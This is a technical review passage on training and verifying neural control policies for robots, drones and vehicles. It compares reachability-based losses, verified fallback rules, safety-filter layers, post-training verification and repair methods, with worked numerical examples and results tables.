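- the volume that the box shares with the goal, or with an obstacle
- the volume of the box
- the change in the box's limits from one step to the next, counted only from a chosen step onward

Overlap with the goal is desirable, so its weight in the loss is negative. If a box misses the goal entirely, the overlap term has no gradient, so the distance term must first move the box until it overlaps the goal.

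The designers chose every weight by hand for each task and kept it fixed during training:

| Task | Distance to goal | Overlap with goal | Obstacles | Volume | Change in limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, two obstacles | 8 | −15 | 20 | 0.5 | – |
| Unicycle, test of tightness | 8 | −15 | – | 0.05 or 4 | – |
| Unicycle, invariant set | 8 | −15 | 20 | – | 100 |
| Drone | 50 | −50 | 500 and 100 | 40 | – |

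The table corrects apparent misprints. The published weights for the two-obstacle task are 20 on overlap with the goal and −15 on overlap with the obstacles, which would steer the vehicle into the obstacles and away from the goal. The published weight on goal overlap in the invariant-set task also lacks its minus sign.

The unicycle is a wheeled vehicle with a position and a heading. It starts within 0.1 of a known point and has to pass two obstacles on the way to a goal about nine units away. Its policy has three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units, and the proof covers 24 steps. The drone's policy has layers of 24, 48 and 24 units, and its proof covers 20 steps of 0.4 time units each. If the unit is a second, the proof covers eight seconds of flight, compared with 0.3 seconds for VSRL's three-dimensional drone. But this drone is much simpler, because it has six state variables instead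 of twelve and the policy sets its acceleration directly, without having to tilt it first.

Differentiating the bounds also makes training faster. On the Van der Pol oscillator, training took 44.5 seconds, compared with 187.6 seconds for a reimplementation of *Verification in the Loop*, which estimates its gradients by running the verifier on nearby controllers. The older method worked on the oscillator but performed poorly on the unicycle, though the unicycle comparison is not exact because the two methods used slightly different losses.

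### What is relaxed, and what still needs checking

"Relaxed" describes the verifier, which uses CROWN's bounds instead of exact ranges. The safety requirement is not relaxed. CROWN is sound, so if none of its boxes intersect an obstacle, safety is proved without an exact verifier.

The finished weights still need a check, which takes little compute, because the loss doesn't show whether the policy is safe. Training on the drone ended at a loss of 2,382. One term in that loss penalises any box that comes within 1 unit of an obstacle's surface, and the drone's goal is only 0.7 units from one, so even a perfect policy would have a positive penalty. In VEL, by contrast, a loss of zero proves that the policy is safe.

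An exact or more computationally intensive verifier becomes useful when the quick check fails. With a linear policy, the unicycle's sampled runs avoided both obstacles, but CROWN's boxes touched one of them. That policy may be safe, but CROWN can't prove it. The neural policy's boxes missed both obstacles.

The paper warns that a policy trained with penalties of this kind may still break its specification. For such cases, it suggests bounding several steps together and training separate policies for different parts of the starting set, both ideas from VSRL.

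### The same behaviour with tighter bounds

The volume term is meant to make the policy easy to verify. To isolate its effect, the paper compares two unicycle policies trained with volume weights of 0.05 and 4. Sampled runs of the two look almost identical, but CROWN's boxes are much tighter for the policy with the larger weight. Most of the extra volume around the other policy therefore comes from loose bounds, which training can tighten without visibly changing how the vehicle moves.

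This matters most when a robot has to check its own plans as it moves, because it may have time only for a fast verifier. However, the evidence comes from one pair of policies on one task with no obstacle term. Near an obstacle, tighter boxes might require a different route.

A box can be small and still unsafe. Suppose the cart's action is −kx + θ, where k is the strength of the pull and θ is the push. CROWN's box after one step has a width of 0.2(1 − k), so a volume penalty raises k but doesn't affect the push. With k = 1 and a push of 1.2, every cart lands at 1.2, so the box has zero width but is past the limit of 1.

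Volume can also be misleading in two dimensions. A box 4 units long and 0.01 wide has an area of 0.04, less than half that of a square with sides of 0.3, but the box is far more likely to reach an obstacle. Adding the widths instead gives 4.01 for the box and 0.6 for the square.

### A region the vehicle never leaves

The term for changes in the box's limits is meant to produce a permanent guarantee. If the box at one step lies inside the previous box, the previous box is forward invariant. Without this term, the boxes often kept growing or moved past the goal.

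In the experiment, the designers applied the term from step 22 of a 40-step horizon. After 16,400 training rounds, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. If the first 22 boxes also avoid the obstacles, the finite proof extends to all time, unlike VSRL's proofs.

The invariant region is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal is a square with sides of 1 unit. A vehicle could therefore remain about 3 units short of the goal forever. The term may contribute to this because it penalises any change in the limits, including the shrinking that would bring the vehicle closer to the goal.

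### Controllers that see only images

So far, the policy has received the robot's state as a few numbers. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that receive only a camera image, which makes verification harder for two reasons. Nobody has a formula for the image a camera will record from a given position, since it depends on light, road texture and much else. The set of possible images is also enormous, because a 64 × 64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, and most combinations of pixel values look like nothing a camera would record. VSRL, which had to verify the policy over every combination, failed completely on the drone task.

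Ma and colleagues replace the camera with a generator, a neural network trained on about 20,000 pairs of states and images. It produces an image from the state and ten numbers between −1 and 1, which stand for everything else that affects the image. The verifier can then chain the generator and the policy into one network. It bounds the action over all values of the ten numbers, uses the known equations of motion to find the next set of states, and repeats this for K steps.

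Each calculation begins from a single starting state instead of a box. This keeps the sets small, since at first only the image can vary, but it proves nothing about other starting states. Ma and colleagues therefore draw N starting states at random and count the number V for which the verifier can prove K safe steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

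V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

They use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, so the deduction is about 0.03. If 1,900 of the sampled states pass, the guarantee is 92%. If all 2,000 pass, it is only 97%, because the formula, though simple, is loose near 100%. An exact binomial calculation would give 99.85%.

Ma and colleagues call this guarantee semi-probabilistic. The distinction between its two parts matters in practice. If a particular angle of sunlight makes a car leave its lane but occurs only once in 10,000 runs, 2,000 ordinary test runs would probably miss it. The verifier covers it from every sampled starting state, if the generator can produce the image.

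That condition is an assumption, without a proof or a confidence level. It requires that for every state and every visual condition, the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. To test it, Ma and colleagues searched for the extra numbers that best reproduced each image in a separate test set. The average error fell quickly as they allowed more numbers, but the assumption must hold for every image, and the average can be low even when a few images have large errors.

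The generator's training images also don't reach the safety limit. In the lane-following simulator CARLA, they cover positions up to 0.8 metres from the lane's centre, while the limit is 1 metre. In X-Plane, a flight simulator used here for taxiing aircraft, they cover up to 10 metres, while the limit is 12.5 metres. A reachable set can therefore enter the outer fifth of the permitted area, where the generator had no training images.

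### Imitation plus a bound

For a starting state s, the training loss is

L(s) = λ₁ · L_perf(s) + λ₂ · L_safety(s)

On the three driving and taxiing tasks, L_perf measures how far the policy's actions are from recorded ones. The policy starts as a copy of a well-tuned conventional controller. On the drone task, L_perf is PPO's standard loss. The main text doesn't give values for λ₁ and λ₂ or describe a rule for changing them. Only their ratio affects the balance between the two terms.

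The safety loss uses the verifier's bounds on a single score, such as the distance from the lane's centre, where left is negative and right is positive. It adds the sizes of the lower and upper bounds over K steps and divides the sum by K − 1. For K = 11 and a limit of 1 metre on either side, it gives the following:

| Verified range of distances (metres) | Safety loss | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
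| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.06 | yes |
| 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.13 | no |
| −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.15 | yes |

The loss stays positive after the proof succeeds, and an unproved range can have a lower loss than a proved one. Whatever the limit is, the loss encourages the policy to stay close to the centre and keep its reachable set narrow. This conflicts little with performance on the driving and taxiing tasks, because the score used to judge the policies also falls with distance from the centre.

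As in VSRL, training begins with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages. Because the formula divides by K − 1, lengthening the horizon also lowers the weight on each bound. An extra metre on a bound adds λ₂/4 to the loss at K = 5 but only λ₂/20 at K = 21, even though a longer horizon makes the limit harder to meet. The formula is undefined at K = 1, so the curriculum has to start with at least two steps.

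Ma and colleagues compensate for some of this through their choice of training examples. They store difficult starting states and score each one by η, its safety loss plus the amount by which each bound exceeds the limit. They then sample the stored states in proportion to e^(αη), where α is a constant. With α = 5, a state with a score of 0.5 is sampled about seven times as often as one with a score of 0.1, which has much the same effect as multiplying its loss by seven. The sampling therefore has part of the effect of a separate multiplier for each state, as in ALaM. Unlike a multiplier, it keeps no record of past violations, and the stored states always make up the same share of each batch.

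### Results on the road and in the air

Ma and colleagues compared their method with VSRL, RESPO and a method based on barrier functions. Across 100 test runs per task, each 200 steps long, their method earned good rewards on the driving and taxiing tasks and clearly the highest reward of the safe-training methods on the drone task. The share of starting states guaranteed to be safe was also much higher than for the other methods. One driving task used a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. For that task, Ma and colleagues adapted the CARLA generator with 400 photographs they had labelled by hand.

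The drone has to fly past an obstacle, but its safety guarantee does not rule out hitting it. The listed safety properties are an altitude between 0.2 and 15 metres and a tilt of at most 1.2 radians (69 degrees).

The images are also small, at 8 × 16 pixels for driving and taxiing and 64 × 64 for the drone, and all are greyscale. Ma and colleagues list the low resolution and the small number of extra inputs to the generator among their method's limitations.

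### A dynamics model that is easy to bound

A reachable set depends on the model of the robot as well as on the policy, so training can make the model easier to verify too. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, do this with a system called DiffReach. Their loss for a neural model of a robot is

L_total = L_pred + λ · L_reach

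L_pred is the error in the model's predictions over several steps. L_reach is the average of log(1 + V) over the training examples, where V is the sum of the widths of the reachable boxes over all steps and state variables. The boxes start from a recorded state with an uncertainty of ε in every variable.

The weight λ is fixed, but because of the logarithm, an extra unit of width adds about λ/(1 + V) to the loss, which is λ/100 when V is 99 and λ/2 when V is 1. The penalty per unit of width therefore rises as the boxes shrink, but never exceeds λ. VSRL's weight follows a similar curve but, unlike the logarithmic penalty, depends on the level of the main loss. Shen and Chou chose the logarithm to keep the gradients stable when volumes vary widely.

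The curriculum lengthens the horizon from one step to its full length, quickly at first and then more slowly, while lowering ε from a large value to the one the designer wants. CAROL raises its own ε instead. A likely reason for lowering ε is that one-step boxes give little signal unless they start large, but large boxes can grow too big over many steps to give a useful gradient.

Training a model this way carries a risk that training a policy does not. A policy can really bring neighbouring states closer together, but changing the model does nothing to the robot. For example, suppose a real system multiplies its state by 1.2 at every step, and training fits a model that multiplies it by a. The training states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, ε is 0.1, and for simplicity the penalty is the width of the one-step box with λ = 1. The loss is then

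(1.2 − a)²/3 + 0.2a

which is lowest at a = 0.9. After ten steps, the real system has spread an initial uncertainty of ±0.1 to ±0.62, while the model's reachable set has shrunk to ±0.035. The set is a correct bound for the model and excludes most of the states that the real system can reach.

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and they suggest widening the sets by a measured bound on the model's error, as CAROL does. Their results give some evidence that this error was not a severe problem. With the trained drone model, the median reachable set had 1.3 to 1.9 times the volume of a densely sampled one, even over five times the usual horizon. Comparing volumes doesn't establish that the sets are in the right place, but their plots show real trajectories closely matching the certified regions.

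They train controllers with the same penalty, replacing L_pred with a loss for imitating a conventional controller and following its path. The experiments cover a drone and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Most of the networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, and the largest has three layers of 96. On 1,000 test cases per comparison, the trained models and controllers had much tighter reachable sets and were only slightly less accurate at prediction or tracking.

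### A hundredfold speed-up

DiffReach computes a ten-step sequence of reachable sets about 100 times faster than CROWN applied to a chain of ten network copies. The test used 128 starting sets and an untrained network with three layers of 96 units. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because CROWN bounds all the steps together.

Restarting from a box at each step would also be fast, but looser. DiffReach keeps most of the relations between variables by writing the state as

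c + Az + remainder

where c is the centre, z is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that describe the starting state, A is a matrix, and the remainder is a small box that absorbs the errors. A cart that starts in [0, 0.2] is at 0.1 + 0.1z. Its next position, 0.5x + θ, is then 0.05 + θ + 0.05z, which is exact and still refers to the same z. If a system turns its state by 45 degrees, the matrix A turns with it, and only the remainder suffers from the wrapping effect. The arrays keep the same size at every step, so a graphics card can process many sets in parallel.

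For motion in continuous time, DiffReach also encloses all the motion between steps. The main alternative, an interval method called immrax, ran slightly faster on a drone but gave much looser sets, and in the worst case 95% of them were infinite.

Some of the time saved can go towards computing tighter sets. Splitting one starting set into eight pieces cut the volume of the resulting set by 70%, while the time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. DiffReach also handled a group of six linked drones with 72 state variables in total. Bounding two seconds of their flight took 0.20 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs.

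Long horizons remain difficult in continuous time. When Shen and Chou extended the drone controller's horizon fivefold, 42% of the test cases ended with infinite sets. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

Reachable sets can be computed fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou's planner samples many sequences of actions, computes reachable sets for each, and adds a penalty if the sets are unsafe or too large. It ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm pushing the T-shaped block, or five times a second when it also refined the best plan by gradient descent. In simulation, planning this way with the specially trained models made little difference under small disturbances but succeeded more often under large ones. The evaluation on the real arm was only qualitative. Safety is also only a penalty here, so the planner can choose an unsafe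 plan if every plan it sampled is unsafe.

### What a multiplier could change

None of these papers compares its weights with dual ascent, but their formulas and results suggest where a multiplier would help.

A Lagrange multiplier would fit most naturally in the unicycle and drone tasks of the relaxed-verification method, because the obvious limit for overlap with an obstacle is zero. The designers had to find weights of 20, 100 and 500 by hand, and they concede that fixed penalties may not be enough. A multiplier for each obstacle would keep rising until the overlap disappeared. The volume weight seems to need less tuning, since changing it 80-fold had almost no visible effect on the vehicle's behaviour.

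The camera-based policies also have a clear limit, the edge of the lane. A multiplier that responded to the distance between the verified range and that edge would fall once the range was well inside the lane, while the fixed weight keeps pulling the policy towards the centre. Switching to such a multiplier may gain little reward on the driving and taxiing tasks, because the policy also scores best at the centre. The balance between safety and reward matters more for the drone, whose reward covers forward speed and smoothness.

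DiffReach sets no limit for a multiplier to enforce, so a designer would first have to decide how wide the reachable sets may be. The curriculum would also interfere with a multiplier, because V changes whenever the horizon or ε does, even if the model stays the same, and the multiplier would adjust as if these changes were violations or slack. A fixed λ avoids this problem, but Shen and Chou don't give its value or report results for other values, so the slight loss of accuracy they report applies only to one unknown setting.

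Another way to deal with a persistent violation is to tighten the bound instead of increasing the violation's weight. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* recommends dividing the state space into pieces and averaging a clipped loss over them. If training can't bring a piece's loss to zero, the software splits that piece and trains on the parts. This recovers reward that the policy would lose if a higher weight made it satisfy a looser bound.

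Splitting also raises the difficult region's weight in the average. If one of ten pieces fails and the software splits it into eight, that region supplies 8 of 17 pieces, and its share of the average grows from 10% to 47%. On a two-dimensional drone, a model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

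## Enforcing safety outside the training loss

Most of the systems described so far turn the verifier's result into a loss or a reward, which training improves but may not fully optimize. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) raises the usual objection that such penalties "permit trade-offs" and do not by themselves guarantee that a model will comply on future inputs. The final check of the weights can still fail, as it did on part of the starting set for VSRL's first drone controllers.

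Other methods get their safety guarantee from outside the training loss. Some use a safety filter, also called a shield, to correct the policy's actions as it runs. Others check or edit the policy after training.

### A verified rule behind the network

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that repeatedly verifying a neural network during training is computationally infeasible. Its system, REVEL, pairs the network with a simple symbolic controller made of linear rules and verifies only the rules.

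Suppose a policy moves the cart at each step and must keep its position x between 0 and 1. The rule "move by −0.5x + 0.5" always keeps the cart in this range, because it takes every position in [0, 1] to a position in [0, 1]. If a network at position 0.8 proposes a move of 0.3, the cart would reach 1.1, so REVEL uses the rule's move of 0.1 instead. A proposal of 0.15 would take the cart to 0.95, where the rule can still keep it in range, so REVEL allows it. The check covers only the proposed move, so it takes no longer for a large network than for a small one.

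Training repeats three steps:

1. Lift: REVEL attaches a network to the current verified rule.
2. Update: reinforcement learning improves the network, while the rule replaces any move that fails the check.
3. Project: REVEL looks for a new rule that imitates the combined policy closely and that the verifier can prove safe. This becomes the next fallback.

The last step matters because a cautious fallback lowers the reward every time it takes over. If the reward is higher near position 1, imitation might produce the rule "move by 1 − x", which goes straight to 1 and is just as safe. From 0.8, it moves the cart by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

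The guarantee holds even during exploration. No loss-based method can offer this, because a policy that is still learning to be safe will sometimes be unsafe. The designer has to supply a worst-case model of the environment and an initial verified rule. In the experiments, REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where constrained policy optimisation (CPO) did not, and some of its policies outperformed those from earlier methods of verified exploration. However, its gradients are approximate, and it can improve its fallback only as far as simple rules can imitate the network.

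### A layer that corrects each action

REVEL discards an unsafe proposal entirely. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with the nearest safe action:

action = the u in K(x) that is closest to the network's proposal

where K(x) is the set of permitted actions in state x. On the cart, a proposal of 0.3 at position 0.8 becomes 0.2. The correction is the last layer of the policy, and training can differentiate through it.

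Choosing K(x) is the difficult part because an action can be harmless now and still make a later crash unavoidable. The method, PS2-RL, relies on a backup policy that can return the system to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. At each decision, the layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how the proposed action would change the backup's path. It permits only actions after which the backup policy can still return the system safely.

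A better backup gives the main policy more freedom. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres from 10 metres per second. If its backup brakes only half as hard, the car can go no faster than about 7 metres per second to stop within the same distance. PS2-RL therefore trains the backup first, by reinforcement learning, to return quickly and safely from as many states as possible. For a simulated drone, the learned backup could return safely from 84% of relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed backup. The learned backup needs no separate proof, because the layer checks its path from each state as it arises.

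The theorem holds for any weights in the main network, provided that the model is exact and the system starts in a state where the backup works. The guarantee therefore also holds while the main policy explores. But the backup learns by trial and error, and in the drone experiment the main policy started from a network trained without the layer. The system can break the limits during either kind of training, so both should be done in a simulator.

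The drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top is 0.5 metres above a ceiling that it must not cross. Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Typical position error (m) | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.59 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 1.34 | 100% |
| Switching to a learned recovery policy | 1.99 | 100% |
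| Barrier-function filter | 3.71 | 100% |
| High fixed penalty | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Low fixed penalty | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 10.62 | 70.0% |

The last four methods learn from sampled violations, so the table does not test training on a verifier's bound. The high penalty was almost perfectly safe, with a worst overshoot of 4 millimetres, but its position error was about twice that of PS2-RL.

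A second task gives a better idea of how much the layer increases tracking error. A vehicle has to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, in a lane that extends only 1.8 metres to either side. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly inside the lane and stayed at the edge whenever the path left it would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. PS2-RL's error was 0.53 metres, so the layer and imperfect training together added less than 0.2 metres. The Lagrangian method had almost the same error, 0.52 metres, but stayed safe in only 30% of episodes.

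Yun and colleagues also removed the layer from their best drone policy after training. The drone then crossed the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 metres on average, almost as far as the loop itself extends above it. Training through the layer may explain this. In the cart example, the layer turns every proposal above 0.2 into 0.2, so its slope there is zero and training gets no signal to lower a proposal of 0.3, whereas a verified loss would keep pushing the proposal down.

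The network had still adapted to the layer in other ways. When Yun and colleagues added the same layer to a network that had trained without one, the drone was safe, but the network trained through the layer had tracking errors 41% to 45% lower.

### A penalty in training and a filter at run time

Cirrincione and Fagiolini use both a Lagrange multiplier and a filter. Their policy adds a learned correction to a classical controller for a robot arm. A learned function V measures how far the arm is from its intended motion, and the constraint requires V to shrink at a minimum rate. This is a stability condition, so the arm can satisfy it and still hit an obstacle.

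The motor torques τ affect the rate of change of V linearly, so at each state the condition has the form b·τ ≤ c. The nearest torque that satisfies it has a simple formula:

corrected τ = τ − b · max(0, b·τ − c) / |b|²

The filter can therefore run at every step without solving an optimisation problem. But when b is zero, the motors have no immediate influence on V. The guarantee then requires V to shrink on its own, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini check this only on samples.

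The correction also becomes very large in states where b is small but not zero. With one motor and a violation of 1, the correction is 1 when b is 1, but 100 when b is 0.01. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute their worst result to this effect. On a two-joint arm with no load, their new controller had a tracking error of 22.1 radians, compared with 0.50 for the classical controller alone. With a load of 0.4 kilograms, its error was 53% lower than the classical controller's. Across their main comparison of eight loads at two levels of friction, the new controller had the lower error in only three of the 16 cases.

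The filter also depends on a learned model of the arm, so a guarantee for the real arm needs a safety margin to account for the model's inaccuracy. The version without this margin lacks the stronger guarantee but gave the best results. In a separate test at 0.4 kilograms, it cut the error by 41%, while the version with the margin had an error 6% higher than the classical controller's.

Even with the multiplier, the filter still acted in 36% of steps at the end of training on a simulated seven-joint arm. One reason may be the constraint's loose limit, which is 1.5 times the 75th percentile of the classical controller's own violations. Another possible reason is that the paper's code listing measures the violation after the filter has corrected the torque, and passes the penalty to the policy's loss as a constant, with no gradient. If the experiments used the same code, the multiplier could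 not have trained the policy to need fewer corrections.

### Verification after training

A designer can also wait until after training to use the verifier. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a wheeled robot with a Lagrange multiplier on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. The POLAR verifier then bounds the actions the policy could take in each visited state if its sensor readings were slightly wrong.

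The proof establishes only those bounds. The method, VIA, tests whether the actions are safe by picking nine from the proved range, simulating each for one control interval and checking for a collision. He et al. state that this is a sampled test, not a proof that the moving robot is safe. They report a safety rate, the share of visited states that pass the test.

VIA reached its goal in 98.3% of simulated runs and had a safety rate of 99.1%, both higher than for any of the six other methods. He and colleagues argue that the safety rate shows risks that can't be seen in the average cost. RCPO, another Lagrangian method, had a lower average cost than VIA but a lower safety rate and more collisions.

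Their other results suggest that the safety rate can hide risks too. TD3, which had no safety constraint, collided in 15% of runs and RCPO in 4%, yet TD3 had the higher safety rate (98.4% against 97.4%). When He and colleagues moved VIA to a real robot, its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%, while its safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. Much of this is because the safety rate counts states, while the collision rate counts runs. If a robot crashes at the end of a 100-step run and only the last state fails the check, 99% of the states still pass.

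Verification at this stage also offers no way to fix the states that fail. He et al. suggest using the width of the proved action range as a cost in future training, which would make VIA similar to the loss-based methods.

### Repairing the parts that fail

The experiments with ReachECO, the cell-by-cell repair method of Kresse and colleagues, show how differently editing and retraining can affect the same controller.

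In the cruise-control task, a car must not hit the one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time. When it was given the states that make a crash unavoidable, verification and repair took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's actions. Given the same information, retraining on the verifier's counterexamples also produced a proof of safety, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the actions. A different retraining method, which was given only the definition of a crash, produced no proof, and in some runs the reward fell sharply.

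The repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original controllers were losing reward in crashes. Repairing a controller that was already safe in practice would raise its reward less.

One such controller steered a car in two dimensions and had no violations in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO obtained a proof of safety in 42 seconds by changing only 39 cells, several of which the sampled runs almost never visited. The original controller may have had a rare fault in those cells, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

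The search is slow when the fix has to come many steps before the failure. In a smaller version of the cruise-control task, repair took 163 seconds on average without any record of hopeless states and 3 seconds with complete knowledge of them.

### The price of each guarantee

The table sets these methods beside VSRL, which trains on a verifier's bound.

| Method | When the guarantee holds | What the designer must know | Extra work at run time | Effect on reward |
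|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | During exploration and afterwards | A worst-case model and a first safe rule | A check of each action | Better than some earlier verified methods |
| PS2-RL | Whenever the layer is on | An exact model and a small safe region | 0.3 to 0.8 milliseconds per decision | Best tracking among the fully safe methods |
| Learned stability filter | Whenever the filter is on, under conditions checked on samples | The arm's equations and a bound on model error | One formula | From much better to far worse than the classical controller |
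| VIA | After training, for action bounds only | The network's weights and the size of sensor errors | None | Highest success rate in its tests |
| ReachECO | After a successful repair | A sound model of the motion | A small circuit patch | Higher on cruise control |
| VSRL | After training, if the proof succeeds | A model that the verifier can bound | Choosing a controller at the start | From 2% above to 44% below the best other method |

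Safety during exploration matters most when a policy learns on real equipment. REVEL and PS2-RL both need a good model of the equipment, but policies often have to learn on real equipment because no such model exists. For a policy that trains in a simulator, a proof of safety at the end of training is usually enough.

The run-time figures also depend on the hardware. Yun and colleagues timed their layer on a data-centre graphics card, which a small drone could not carry. One way to reduce the computation is to verify only the states the system could soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a learned certificate over those states and triggers a fail-safe before the system leaves the region where the certificate holds.

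Another way to enforce safety outside the training loss is to do the proof in advance. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), training on counterexamples produces a certificate, a verifier proves it, and a filter then uses it to determine when to override the controller. The filter still needs the system's true state, so a faulty sensor can make it fail even when the certificate is correct.

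### How often a filter has to act

A safety loss that guarantees nothing can still be useful if it produces policies that a later check can prove safe and that a filter rarely has to correct. VSRL's drone controllers and the unicycle policies trained with a volume penalty are good evidence that such a loss produces policies that can be proved safe.

The evidence about filters is indirect. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's policy in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also reads the safety sensors and picks the action. The verifier checks only the small network, but it does so for every list of numbers the large model could send. A filter then monitors the robot only in the part of the input space that the verifier could not certify.

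| Task | Certified share of inputs | Steps corrected | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

No violations occurred in any of these tests with the filter on. The certificates are statistical and allow up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe.

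Results from the two indoor robots show that even rare corrections can interfere with the task. With the off-the-shelf model, the filter prevented violations in 2.7% of runs but lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. A replacement action can be safe and still leave the robot stuck or facing the wrong way. Corsi and colleagues point out that even the safe action closest to the original may not be the best one for the task.

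They also argue that the filter interferes less when the certified region is larger, which would favour training on the verifier's bound. Their formula for the lost reward supports this only in principle. In the simple arena, with 500 steps and 0.6% of inputs uncertified, it allows a loss of at least three times the maximum return, so it sets no useful limit. In the table, the off-the-shelf model has a larger certified share than the custom one but about nine times as many corrections. The number of corrections depends on whether the certified region covers the states that the robot visits, and training on a verified loss averaged over the whole input space may enlarge the region elsewhere.

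The policy and the filter also have to use the same definition of safety. A VSRL drone can be proven to stay clear of the ground for 15 steps and still be falling too fast for any backup to recover. PS2-RL's layer would correct such a policy despite the proof.

None of the policies in this section's filter experiments was trained on a verifier's bound. A direct test would train two policies on the same task, one with a verified loss and one without, put the same filter behind both, and compare the filter's corrections and the reward.
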